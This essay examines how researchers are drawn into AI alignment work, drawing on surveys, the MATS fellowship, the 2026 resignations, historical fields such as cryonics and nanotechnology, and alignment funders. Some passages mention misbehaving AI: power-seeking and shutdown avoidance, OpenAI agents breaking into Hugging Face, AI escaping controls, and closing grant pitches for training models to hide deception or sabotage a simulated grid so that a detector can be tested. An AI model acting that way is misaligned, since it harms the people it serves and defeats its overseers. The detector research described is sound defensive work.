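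*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. This suggests that opinion has hardened, because a slowdown is a much stronger demand than more safety research. But respondents may want one to protect jobs or limit the power of large companies, so the result doesn't show that half of researchers now rank extinction as the top risk.

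### From concern to a career

Some researchers may doubt the existential argument because they have never come across it. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The term is the usual name for Bowman's point that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on this point.

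The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, in which case a good explanation could attract many recruits. But people who are already worried may be more likely to seek out the arguments, while those who find the subject implausible don't read about it. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Vael Gates and Collin Burns came closer to testing persuasion by giving researchers essays to read.

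These surveys also did not follow respondents to see who later took up safety work. Someone who wants the field to give safety a higher priority may want other people to do the research. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may join an AI company hoping to build the technology more carefully than its rivals, as OpenAI's founders hoped to. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still work on the deception detector because the problem is interesting and the job pays well.

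A small pool of committed people can also supply as many recruits as a much larger one. If 3.4% of the 165,226 authors whom the UCL team identified put existential risk first, that pool would contain about 5,600 people. One in ten of them moving into alignment research would add 560 researchers. If 72% of the same authors would like safety research to have higher priority, that pool would contain about 119,000 people, and only about one in 210 would have to move to add the same number. The surveys give rough sizes for the two pools but don't show what share of each would change jobs.

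The AI Impacts and UCL surveys leave out most of the people whom fellowships and courses try to reach. Both sampled published researchers, most of whom had already chosen a specialism. Few undergraduates have published a paper, so their opinions hardly figure in either survey.

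## What brings researchers into safety work

Many researchers accept that AI could be dangerous, but few change what they work on after hearing the argument. The most detailed evidence comes from 2022, when people who wanted more alignment researchers tested their arguments on machine-learning specialists and recorded the responses.

### Eight introductions to AI risk

In a pilot study published in December 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns paid about 28 researchers to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They picked the researchers at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences. Everyone saw the items in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. The table gives the approximate rankings, with a range where several items tied.

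| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt on the unexpected abilities of larger AI systems | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates on what AI researchers think about AI risk | 2nd | 2nd–5th | 2nd |
| Samuel Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety | 3rd–5th | 2nd–5th | 3rd |
| John Schulman on common arguments about alignment | 3rd–5th | 2nd–5th | 4th–7th |
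| Stuart Russell's short overview | 3rd–5th | 2nd–5th | 4th–7th |
| Paul Christiano on current alignment research | 6th–7th | Not ranked | 4th–7th |
| Ajeya Cotra on how deep learning could go dangerously wrong | 6th–7th | 6th–7th | 4th–7th |
| Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8th | 6th–7th | 8th |

Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. In written comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

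Steinhardt's essays received an average liking score of 5.7, and Gates's talk received 5.4. A reader of the study calculated that chance would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Carlsmith's talk came last or joint last on all three questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Other readers objected that Steinhardt's essays barely mention existential risk. A researcher could agree that AI systems gain surprising abilities as they grow without worrying more about extinction. Gates and Burns had not asked whether the material changed anyone's mind, so an article on an unrelated subject could have ranked highest. One reader expected most researchers to finish Steinhardt's essays and continue their careers unaffected. Another thought that a gentle introduction might get people thinking and make them more receptive to the existential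 argument months later. Nobody followed the participants long enough to test either prediction.

The ratings also don't show that mentioning existential risk puts researchers off. Gates's talk discussed it at length and came second. Bowman's appeal warns of catastrophe too, and participants liked it better than the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith. But Bowman works in machine learning and Carlsmith is a philosopher, so participants may have been responding to the author or the type of evidence. One reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped to test how much status matters.

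### What researchers did after a conversation

Earlier in 2022, Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided over both arguments. Some expected developers to catch problems in testing, and others thought nobody would give a system goals that led to such behaviour.

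About three-quarters of respondents thought that humanity would eventually develop AGI. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2023) found that this belief was almost a prerequisite for concern about AI risk, and the UCL survey found much the same two years later.

Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. That proportion is probably too high, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more or have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Many researchers also assumed that companies, governments or somebody else were already dealing with the problem.

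Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15%, or roughly a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. None of them had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Programmes that choose a pitch by how many listeners say they are interested could therefore pick the wrong one.

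Even the 15% is hard to interpret. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who were not interviewed, and some of the dozen might have changed their work anyway as AI advanced. A "new action" could also be much smaller than a career change.

In the interviews, researchers who found both arguments valid tended to have stronger citation records and to work at higher-ranked universities. This counts against the idea that warnings appeal mainly to weaker researchers. However, people with stronger citation records were no more interested in doing alignment research. Gates also examined many relationships without correcting for the likelihood that some would appear by chance.

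While studying in Germany, Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the safety organisation Apollo Research, talked informally with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. He reports in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) that they took him less seriously when he began by talking about extinction, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to understand or control a powerful model.

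Hobbhahn did not advise hiding the risk of extinction, which came up after about half an hour in many of his conversations. He thought speakers were more persuasive when they admitted that experts were uncertain than when they announced that everyone would die. He often found that academics took "AI safety" to mean fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars, and one reader worried that leaving extinction out would preserve this confusion.

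Hobbhahn found that academics rarely changed their work even when they agreed that the problem was serious and knew how to help. Doctoral students saw safety research as a risk to their careers because they might not be able to publish it. Many preferred to describe their existing projects as safety research. Hobbhahn had more success when he suggested a short step from what someone already did, such as moving from reinforcement learning to designing better rewards. Gates likewise found that researchers wanted alignment projects close to their current interests and skills.

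These accounts favour a technical opening for established researchers, but both come from people describing their own outreach, and Hobbhahn did not assign his openings at random. He thought the conversations had become easier over about three years, but could not tell whether the cause was progress in AI, his own better explanations, or the greater trust people had in him once he was a doctoral student. By the end of 2023 he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and campaigners. He found them much more receptive, but estimated that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did.

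### Competition for places

The fellowship programme MATS trains new safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 (5.7%) received offers. In summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications, it accepted 33% of applicants.

A better pitch may not produce more researchers when a programme already turns away more than nine in ten applicants. MATS had about 126 places that summer, and another 1,000 applicants would not have added any unless it had also found the money and supervision for more fellows. The extra applicants could have raised the standard of those chosen or changed the mix of motives among them. MATS has since added an autumn cohort, making three a year.

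About three-quarters of the summer applicants selected the empirical research track, though they could choose several tracks. This fits what Gates and Hobbhahn heard from researchers who wanted concrete technical problems. It may also reflect where applicants expected to find jobs.

MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications for five successive cohorts. Applications fell 26% and then rose 66% over the first three cohorts, and the final rise of 71% came before the resignations of autumn 2026. Changes this large occur without any obvious change in how people talk about AI risk, so a surge in applications after a prominent warning would be weak evidence that the warning caused it.

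### Mixed motives

Training programmes also advertise practical benefits alongside the cause. MATS describes reducing risks from unaligned AI as one of the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problems", and in the same advertisement offers full funding, computing power and mentorship. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, says on its website that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. That could answer the researchers who assumed somebody else was dealing with the problem. But BlueDot also promises to help people build a career "fast" and says that major AI companies and governments recruit from its community. Someone could apply to either programme for the job prospects alone.

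*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that academics were less concerned about funding than people working in industry, perhaps because those in industry have more pay to lose. A grant may therefore do more to recruit an industry engineer than a change in how the risk is framed.

The field's reputation has also changed. In Transformer's article on the field's insularity, AI professor David Krueger recalls that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internal workings of models, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Hobbhahn had made a similar comparison, to Jehovah's Witnesses, to explain why he stopped trying to convert people and just described the problem.

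Some people in the field blame its own messaging for this reputation. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, found that participants commonly complained that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments and put people off with weird or extreme views. Several participants criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI took part, so the interviews don't include its defence of speaking bluntly.

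The share of MATS applicants who were doctoral-level was 20% in the earliest of the five cohorts and 28% in the fourth, which may be a sign of growing prestige. It then fell to 8% in summer 2026, but this may be due to how MATS recorded education, because the levels listed for that cohort add up to only 75% of applicants, compared with at least 98% in the others.

### What entrants report about themselves

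In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its former fellows and received 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers concern how fellows advanced after deciding to enter the field, so they aren't evidence of which argument, if any, first persuaded them to apply. Satisfied alumni were also probably the most likely to reply.

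MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and that about 10% have helped to found organisations or research teams. BlueDot reports that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. Neither figure comes with a comparison to similar applicants whom the programme rejected, some of whom would have found such jobs anyway. "AI safety or security" is also broad enough that the 80% could include an alumnus who protects a company's chatbot from fraudsters but does not work on the danger that MATS was set up to reduce.

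MATS tries to control this kind of drift when it selects fellows. Applicants rank the risks of AI, and MATS scores them from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matches its reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors put 15.1% of the top fifth and 3.8% of the bottom fifth on their lists of preferred candidates. The number of kinds of safety programme or other activity an applicant had taken part in predicted success barely better than chance.

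Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications, so it does not prove that mentors chose people for their beliefs. Applicants who share MATS's priorities may also have more relevant experience, and some may have guessed which answer MATS wanted. A programme that asks about motives can still advertise with a near-term pitch and favour applicants who care about losing control of AI. It would keep fewer of the people the pitch attracted, but a larger share of those it kept would be likely to work on the intended problem. This selection also makes successful fellows a poor guide to what attracts newcomers, because people with other motives are less likely to get in.

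### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the existential framing far more attention than any recruitment campaign had. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the initial training of models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He also thought that colleagues who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

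Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed to work on the problem. Coxon's fear of extinction did not lead him into alignment research. He left the industry, which meant one fewer person making models more capable.

In October, Digital Market Reports described the resignation of David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and called the company's culture "broken". On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who took his advice could continue their research at a university or nonprofit, but they might lose access to the most advanced models. This could change what work alignment researchers are able to do without changing how many there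 are.

The episode is hard to treat as a natural experiment on the existential framing because too much else happened at the same time. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) linked the public's interest to both Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lambert also mentioned OpenAI's breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that attention grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. A student who applied for a fellowship that month might have been responding to the warning, the attack, the mathematical breakthrough or the prospect of a job in a suddenly famous field.

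Any effect on applications will be slow to appear because programmes recruit well in advance. MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on 7 June, three months before Coxon resigned. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) noted that many programmes had closed applications for their winter cohorts by October. No programme appears to have published application figures that would show a change since September.

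Those figures would be more useful if programmes asked applicants when they first considered safety work and what prompted them. If applications for ordinary machine-learning jobs rose too, that would suggest growing interest in AI generally. A rise only in applications to safety programmes would make the warnings a more likely cause, although the break-ins could also explain it.

### An experiment on career choice

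Nobody appears to have randomly assigned researchers to existential or near-term messages and then tracked their careers. A large course or fellowship could do this by randomly sending people one of three invitations to help build a deception detector. One would make the existential case, one would make the near-term case, and the third would describe only the work and the pay. Responses to the third would show how many people wanted the job without either argument.

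Reviewers would not know which invitation each applicant had received, and at this stage they would not score applicants' motives. Otherwise, a programme that prefers people worried about extinction would make the existential invitation look better simply because of that preference. The organisers would check who was doing alignment research, and on which problems, after one year and after three.

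The experiment would need many participants. Suppose a share *p*₁ of people respond to one message and *p*₂ to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers must send each message to about this many people:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If 2% of researchers apply after one message and 3% after the other, the organisers need about 3,800 people for each message to detect the difference. That is feasible, since the UCL team invited many more researchers to its survey. But if the organisers want to compare how many people are working on control of highly capable AI three years later, and the shares are 0.10% and 0.15%, they would need about 78,000 people for each message. The two groups together would include nearly all of the 165,226 authors the UCL team identified.

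A more practical experiment would compare the number and quality of applications, then follow everyone who joined to measure drift. The organisers would have to run it separately for students and established researchers, because Gates and Hobbhahn's evidence comes mostly from people who already had a research subject to give up.

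## How life extension and nanotechnology fared with other scientists

The interviews and essay ratings cover individual researchers over a few months, so they can't show how a whole scientific community responds when advocates promote a dramatic goal for decades. Older fields offer some evidence, and Open Philanthropy looked for it when deciding how to support research on AI risk.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016. Two of them, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had grown very slowly. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny "assemblers" that would make products by precisely bonding atoms together.

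Muehlhauser noticed that both groups of advocates had sought public attention before doing much technical work. They had also disparaged scientists in the fields closest to theirs, cryobiology (the study of how cold affects living things) and chemistry. Those scientists responded with what sociologists call *boundary work*, efforts to mark some people or claims as outside their science. This hurt the advocates, because cryobiology and chemistry were the natural places to find recruits and research money.

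He was very uncertain about this explanation. He had studied both cases quickly, and thought that doubts about whether the ideas could work might entirely explain their slow growth. Experts seldom work on an idea they expect to fail, even if its advocates treat them politely. *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) itself argues only that cryonics has a small but non-negligible chance of being technically feasible.

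Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, shows that a new field can succeed while annoying people in related fields. In the 1960s and 1970s, philosophers and theologians took up questions of medical ethics that American doctors had neglected, and began calling themselves bioethicists. A 1972 survey found that none of the 94 medical schools that replied required a course in the subject. By 1984, 84% did. Muehlhauser thought that $10–20 million from early funders had probably played a major part. But bioethicists could work without doctors' cooperation, whereas alignment research needs people who know machine learning.

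### How cryobiologists shut out cryonics

Relations between cryonicists and cryobiologists began fairly well. Robert Ettinger argued publicly for cryonics in his 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. Darwin, a leading cryonicist, reports in his history *Cold War* (1991) that several cryobiologists then accepted research money from the movement or joined its scientific advisory council. In 1968 one of them, Arthur Rowe, advised by telephone on how to freeze a man who had just died. Rowe later became known for repeating that reviving a frozen person was like turning hamburger back into a cow.

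According to Darwin, colleagues had pressured all the cryobiologists on the council to resign by early 1970. He says cryonicists' own criticism stayed mild until the mid-1970s. If so, the hostility came before the disparagement that Muehlhauser thought had helped cause it. Darwin called himself one of the "generals" in the conflict, so his account of who started it calls for caution.

His history also suggests that cryobiologists objected to the practice of cryonics as well as its grand promise. Cryonicists were already freezing people for money, using methods that nobody had perfected. Some cryobiologists said they would have no quarrel with the movement if it stopped freezing people and paid for basic research instead. In a letter to the Society for Cryobiology's lawyer, the cryobiologist Peter Mazur wrote that association with "body-freezers" would damage his colleagues' careers and might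 drive members away.

In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its bylaws so that its governors could, by a two-thirds vote, refuse or expel anyone who engaged in or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation" (*Bylaws*, 1995). The newsletter *Cryonics* (1983) reported that 92% of voters approved the new bylaws. Turnout was 46% of about 395 members, so roughly 42% of the whole society voted for them.

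The exclusion extended to work unrelated to reviving the dead. In 1985 the society's board refused to publish two research abstracts by cryonicists, including work on cooling dogs after replacing their blood, even though the cryonicists were willing to leave out their affiliations and funding sources. Darwin also describes an organ-preservation researcher whose supervisor threatened to dismiss him over his links to cryonics. This kind of stigma does the most damage among specialists who sympathise with a young field but have careers to lose, and they are the people the field most needs.

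The rule lasted until December 2017, according to a later note on Darwin's article. The society replaced it with a position statement in 2018, and the cryonicists' magazine, Cryonics (2018), announced that the society was "no longer openly hostile".

### How nanotechnology left its prophet behind

Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, published a technical article on molecular engineering in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. The book described assemblers that could copy themselves, make almost anything and greatly lengthen human life. It also warned that runaway assemblers could consume the living world and leave only "grey goo".

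*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) uses interviews, newsletters, press reports and congressional hearings to trace what happened to his idea. In the late 1980s, the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology considered it science fiction, but they found the word useful. In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory applied it to making and measuring things between 0.1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. By that definition, many physicists and chemists were already doing nanotechnology.

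During the 1990s, scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" from the futurists, along with some of their excitement about it. Lobbyists for physics and engineering wanted something that would interest Congress, because biomedical research was getting most of the new money. They won support with nanotechnology. In January 2000, President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million a year (Lane and Kalil, 2005).

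The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, was one of the initiative's main champions. In a published debate in *Nanotechnology*, introduced by the journalist Rudy Baum (2003), Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* had been "the trigger event" for his own work in the field. But he thought assemblers were impossible. He argued that an assembler would have to control every atom in a reaction, and that its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to do so.

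Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, as a factory machine positions parts. Smalley answered that molecules pushed together would seldom react as intended without something like an enzyme to guide them. Known enzymes work in water, where they could not build steel or silicon. Chemists therefore had a scientific reason to reject assemblers, whatever they thought of Drexler's manner.

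Drexler's manner probably didn't help his standing with other scientists. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a conference at which more than 120 of about 300 participants came from universities or government laboratories. Drexler opened his speech by recalling that his mentor had recommended rudeness as a way to advance science, then harshly attacked his critics. He also called the absence of cryonics from national health policy a "national disgrace".

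The timing suggests that scientists were also protecting their budgets. They had mostly ignored the grey-goo warnings until they had a large programme to lose. In April 2000 Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that nanotechnology could help to wipe out humanity. By November, as Granqvist and Laurila recount, scientists were arguing at meetings that such fears were implausible or wrong, and the biophysicist Steven Block said researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". Michael Crichton's bestselling 2002 novel spread the fear further. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, accused leaders of the funding coalition of excluding his vision because they feared public alarm would interfere with their funding. Smalley had openly worried that such speculation threatened public support, which is consistent with part of Drexler's account.

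The federal nanotechnology initiative was already three years old in 2003, when Muehlhauser says President Bush created it. Muehlhauser also writes that Drexler was largely excluded from it, though this happened gradually. Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler to promote his ideas, testified to Congress in April 2003. A draft of that year's nanotechnology law called for a study of whether assembler-based manufacturing could work. According to a 2004 essay in The New Atlantis, an industry group official admitted asking a senator's staff to remove that provision. The final law called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which researchers had already achieved.

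The essay, which is sympathetic to Drexler, argues that politicians believed they were paying for his revolution when they were paying for better materials, such as stain-resistant trousers. A later article in The New Atlantis reported that none of the federal money had gone to his kind of nanotechnology. This is drift on a very large scale, because Drexler's vision helped to raise billions of dollars that other people spent on something else.

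### Two arguments for research on ageing

Research on ageing allows a closer comparison of framings, because a radical and a moderate campaign for it appeared at almost the same time. Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist trained in computer science, led the radical one. He proposed to defeat ageing by repeatedly repairing seven kinds of damage that accumulate in the body, such as worn-out cells that don't die and waste that cells can't break down. He called the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). In 2004 he told the BBC that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60.

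In November 2005, 28 scientists who studied ageing replied in *EMBO Reports* with *Science fact and the SENS agenda*. They pointed out that nobody had shown that any of de Grey's proposed repairs extended the life of any organism. They thought some of the ideas might prove useful after decades of work, but that informed scientists had no respect for the promise to make old people young within our lifetimes.

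*Technology Review* and a foundation that de Grey had helped to start tried to settle the matter by offering $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that SENS was so wrong that it didn't deserve serious debate. In 2006 a panel of five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter, decided that no entry had done so. But they didn't endorse SENS either, and considered it a collection of untested ideas that scientists were free to doubt.

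The moderate campaign began in March 2006, when S. Jay Olshansky, Daniel Perry, Richard Miller and Robert Butler published *In Pursuit of the Longevity Dividend* in the magazine *The Scientist*. They asked the US government for about $3 billion a year, with the aim of delaying ageing by about seven years. They chose seven because an adult's risk of death, and of many diseases of old age, roughly doubles every seven years. If *r* is the risk at some starting age, the risk *t* years later is:

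*r* × 2^(*t*/7)

"In Pursuit of the Longevity Dividend" proposed delaying ageing by about seven years. The risk of death doubles roughly every seven years of adult life, so this delay would halve the risk at every later age. A 70-year-old would face the risks of a 63-year-old today. The paper promised more healthy years, lower medical costs and older people who could keep working, and did not mention living to 1,000.

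Olshansky, Miller and Butler had also signed the attack on de Grey four months earlier. They first said his programme was outside their science, then asked for money for a milder version of the same goal, which was to treat ageing itself instead of one disease at a time.

### Money for healthy years

The moderate argument later became known as geroscience, the study of how ageing causes chronic disease. It won over many scientists and institutions, but it has raised less public money than its advocates hoped. The budget of the US National Institute on Aging grew from about $1.2 billion in 2015 to about $4.4 billion in 2023, but Congress intended most of the increase for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Legislators found it easier to fund research on a disease that frightens voters than on the biology underlying many diseases.

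The TAME trial ran into the same difficulty. Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed it to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays several diseases of old age in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. They discussed the plan with US drug regulators in 2015, and ten years later still had not raised all the money. A respectable framing could get the trial a hearing, but metformin is out of patent, so no company stands to earn much from a good result.

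Newer funders describe their work in terms of health. Saudi Arabia's Hevolution Foundation, which aims to extend healthy lifespan, planned in 2022 to spend up to $1 billion a year and had committed about $400 million by early 2025. ARPA-H, a US agency for ambitious health research, has started a programme to find early signs of healthy ageing so that trials can finish sooner. Altos Labs, which launched in 2022 with $3 billion, presents its work on rejuvenating cells as a way to reverse disease. These funders use more moderate language than de Grey, but some of the science is as ambitious as his.

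Polls suggest that people are more open to life extension when they expect to stay healthy. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 56% said no. In *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2015), Yaniv Donner and colleagues found that most respondents wanted to live at least that long if guaranteed good physical and mental health. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning health. Pew's respondents may also have imagined decades of frailty, in which case the promise of health changed the outcome they were judging as well as its framing.

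### Whether the radicals helped

The radicals' defenders can argue that without the radicals, nobody would have listened to the moderates. The evidence for this is strongest in nanotechnology. Smalley credited Drexler with drawing him into the field, and several other scientists who rejected assemblers still thanked Drexler for creating interest. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that the futurists' stories made the public and the government more receptive to nanotechnology.

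De Grey also brought in people and money. The investor Peter Thiel pledged $3.5 million to his work in 2006, and de Grey later donated most of a large inheritance. One of his proposals, removing worn-out cells, became a mainstream research topic after a 2011 experiment in which it delayed several disorders of ageing in mice. He had picked a promising target, but its later popularity doesn't show that he caused other scientists to pursue it.

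Geroscience might well have developed without de Grey, though perhaps with fewer private donors, because the moderates had their own institutional and scientific base. Butler had been the first director of the National Institute on Aging in the 1970s, and in 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory doubled the lifespan of worms by changing a single gene.

Private donors can sustain an idea that hasn't persuaded other scientists. McCray's *California Dreamin'* describes promoters of space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension who relied on entrepreneurs, foundations and enthusiasts, often because government money was hard to get. Private funding freed them from peer review but also kept many of them at the margins of science.

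### Where the comparison with AI fails

Advocates of cryonics and life extension promised a benefit, while people who frame AI risk as existential warn of a danger. Part of a benefit can still be valuable. Seven more years of health is worth having even if nobody ever lives to 1,000, so de Grey's supporters lose little by backing the moderate programme. People who fear extinction can't accept partial success as easily, because a more reliable chatbot may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

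Nanotechnology is the nearest parallel to AI, since Drexler promised abundance and warned of catastrophe in the same book. Scientists most wanted to disown the warning of catastrophe once they had public money to protect. AI researchers could react the same way if warnings threatened their budgets or their freedom to publish. But nobody had built the assembler Drexler described, so chemists could dismiss the danger by denying that the machine was possible. AI systems exist and have already escaped the controls around them, and some of the field's most eminent scientists have warned of extinction.

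Machine learning would also be much harder to police than cryobiology. About 170 votes were enough to let the Society for Cryobiology expel people, while the UCL team counted more than 165,000 authors of AI papers in about four years. Researchers who dislike talk of extinction can still reject a paper or discourage a student, but no single society could shut alignment research out of the field.

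## Where the money for alignment research has come from

Several of the largest donors to alignment research already feared an AI catastrophe when they began to give, so the field has had more loyal backers than Eric Drexler's nanotechnology did. Their loyalty makes it hard to tell how much money the existential or near-term framing has raised, because donors who believe in the danger might have funded the same research however it was framed.

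### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of alignment research. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff said they expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $352 million to AI work in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

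The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Its organisers say in *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* that they hope to support fairness, freedom and other values "essential for humanity’s survival and flourishing".

The Future of Life Institute has used both framings. In 2015 it gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 projects on "robust and beneficial" AI. In 2021 it announced a programme to reduce existential risk, with money from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin.

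Science funders and governments mostly use milder terms than "existential risk". Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, pays for research on trustworthy AI. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

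Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, is concerned with AI's effects on democracy, work, education and culture. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, puts its safety work under the heading "AI Resilience".

| Funder | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 | "navigating transformative AI" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million | 2026 | "humanity’s survival and flourishing" |
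| Future of Life Institute | $25 million over several years | From 2021 | Reducing existential risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2025 | Trustworthy AI |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy | 2023 | Safe learning-enabled systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over £27 million | February 2026 | AI that is "safe, reliable, and beneficial to society" |
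| ARIA | £59 million | From 2024 | Quantitative safety guarantees |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | From 2025 | A people-centred future with AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $1 billion approved, for all causes | 2026 | "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks" |
| OpenAI | $10 million, partly from Eric Schmidt | 2023 | Aligning superhuman AI |

Many of these totals include a lot of work other than alignment research. Coefficient Giving's figures also cover security and field-building. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* credits the funder's technical team with just over $150 million of the $351 million the funder committed in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34.9 million that year, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classes 86% of that as AI, a category that includes policy work and campaigns.

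Near-term money goes to work even further from alignment research. *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), a Chinese article that AI generated from public information, puts the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, nearly all of it for 208 American community groups. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), the foundation announced another $50 million for such groups, including arts organisations and local newspapers. OpenAI itself promised $1 billion for cyberdefence less than two months after its models broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, describes an offer of AI tools, training and technical help to American providers of essential services. An alignment researcher who adopts near-term language gains little from donors like these unless the project also serves the people the donors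 want to help.

### One project, three calls

The team building the deception detector could apply to funders that describe their goals in very different terms. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* calls for technical work "sufficiently ambitious that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems." The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks how to prevent "actions that pose risks to our collective security", even when AI systems attempt them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for "safety research on open-weight models", which anyone can download and modify. Here is an invented pitch for each.

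> *To the superintelligence grantmaker:* Once an AI can outwit its supervisors, everyone's life may depend on knowing when it lies. We will train models to hide their deception from us and test whether our detector gets better or worse at catching them as they grow more capable.

> *To the UK institute:* An AI model that helps run a power grid could mislead the engineers who check its work. We will instruct models to sabotage a simulated grid and measure how often our detector catches them in time.

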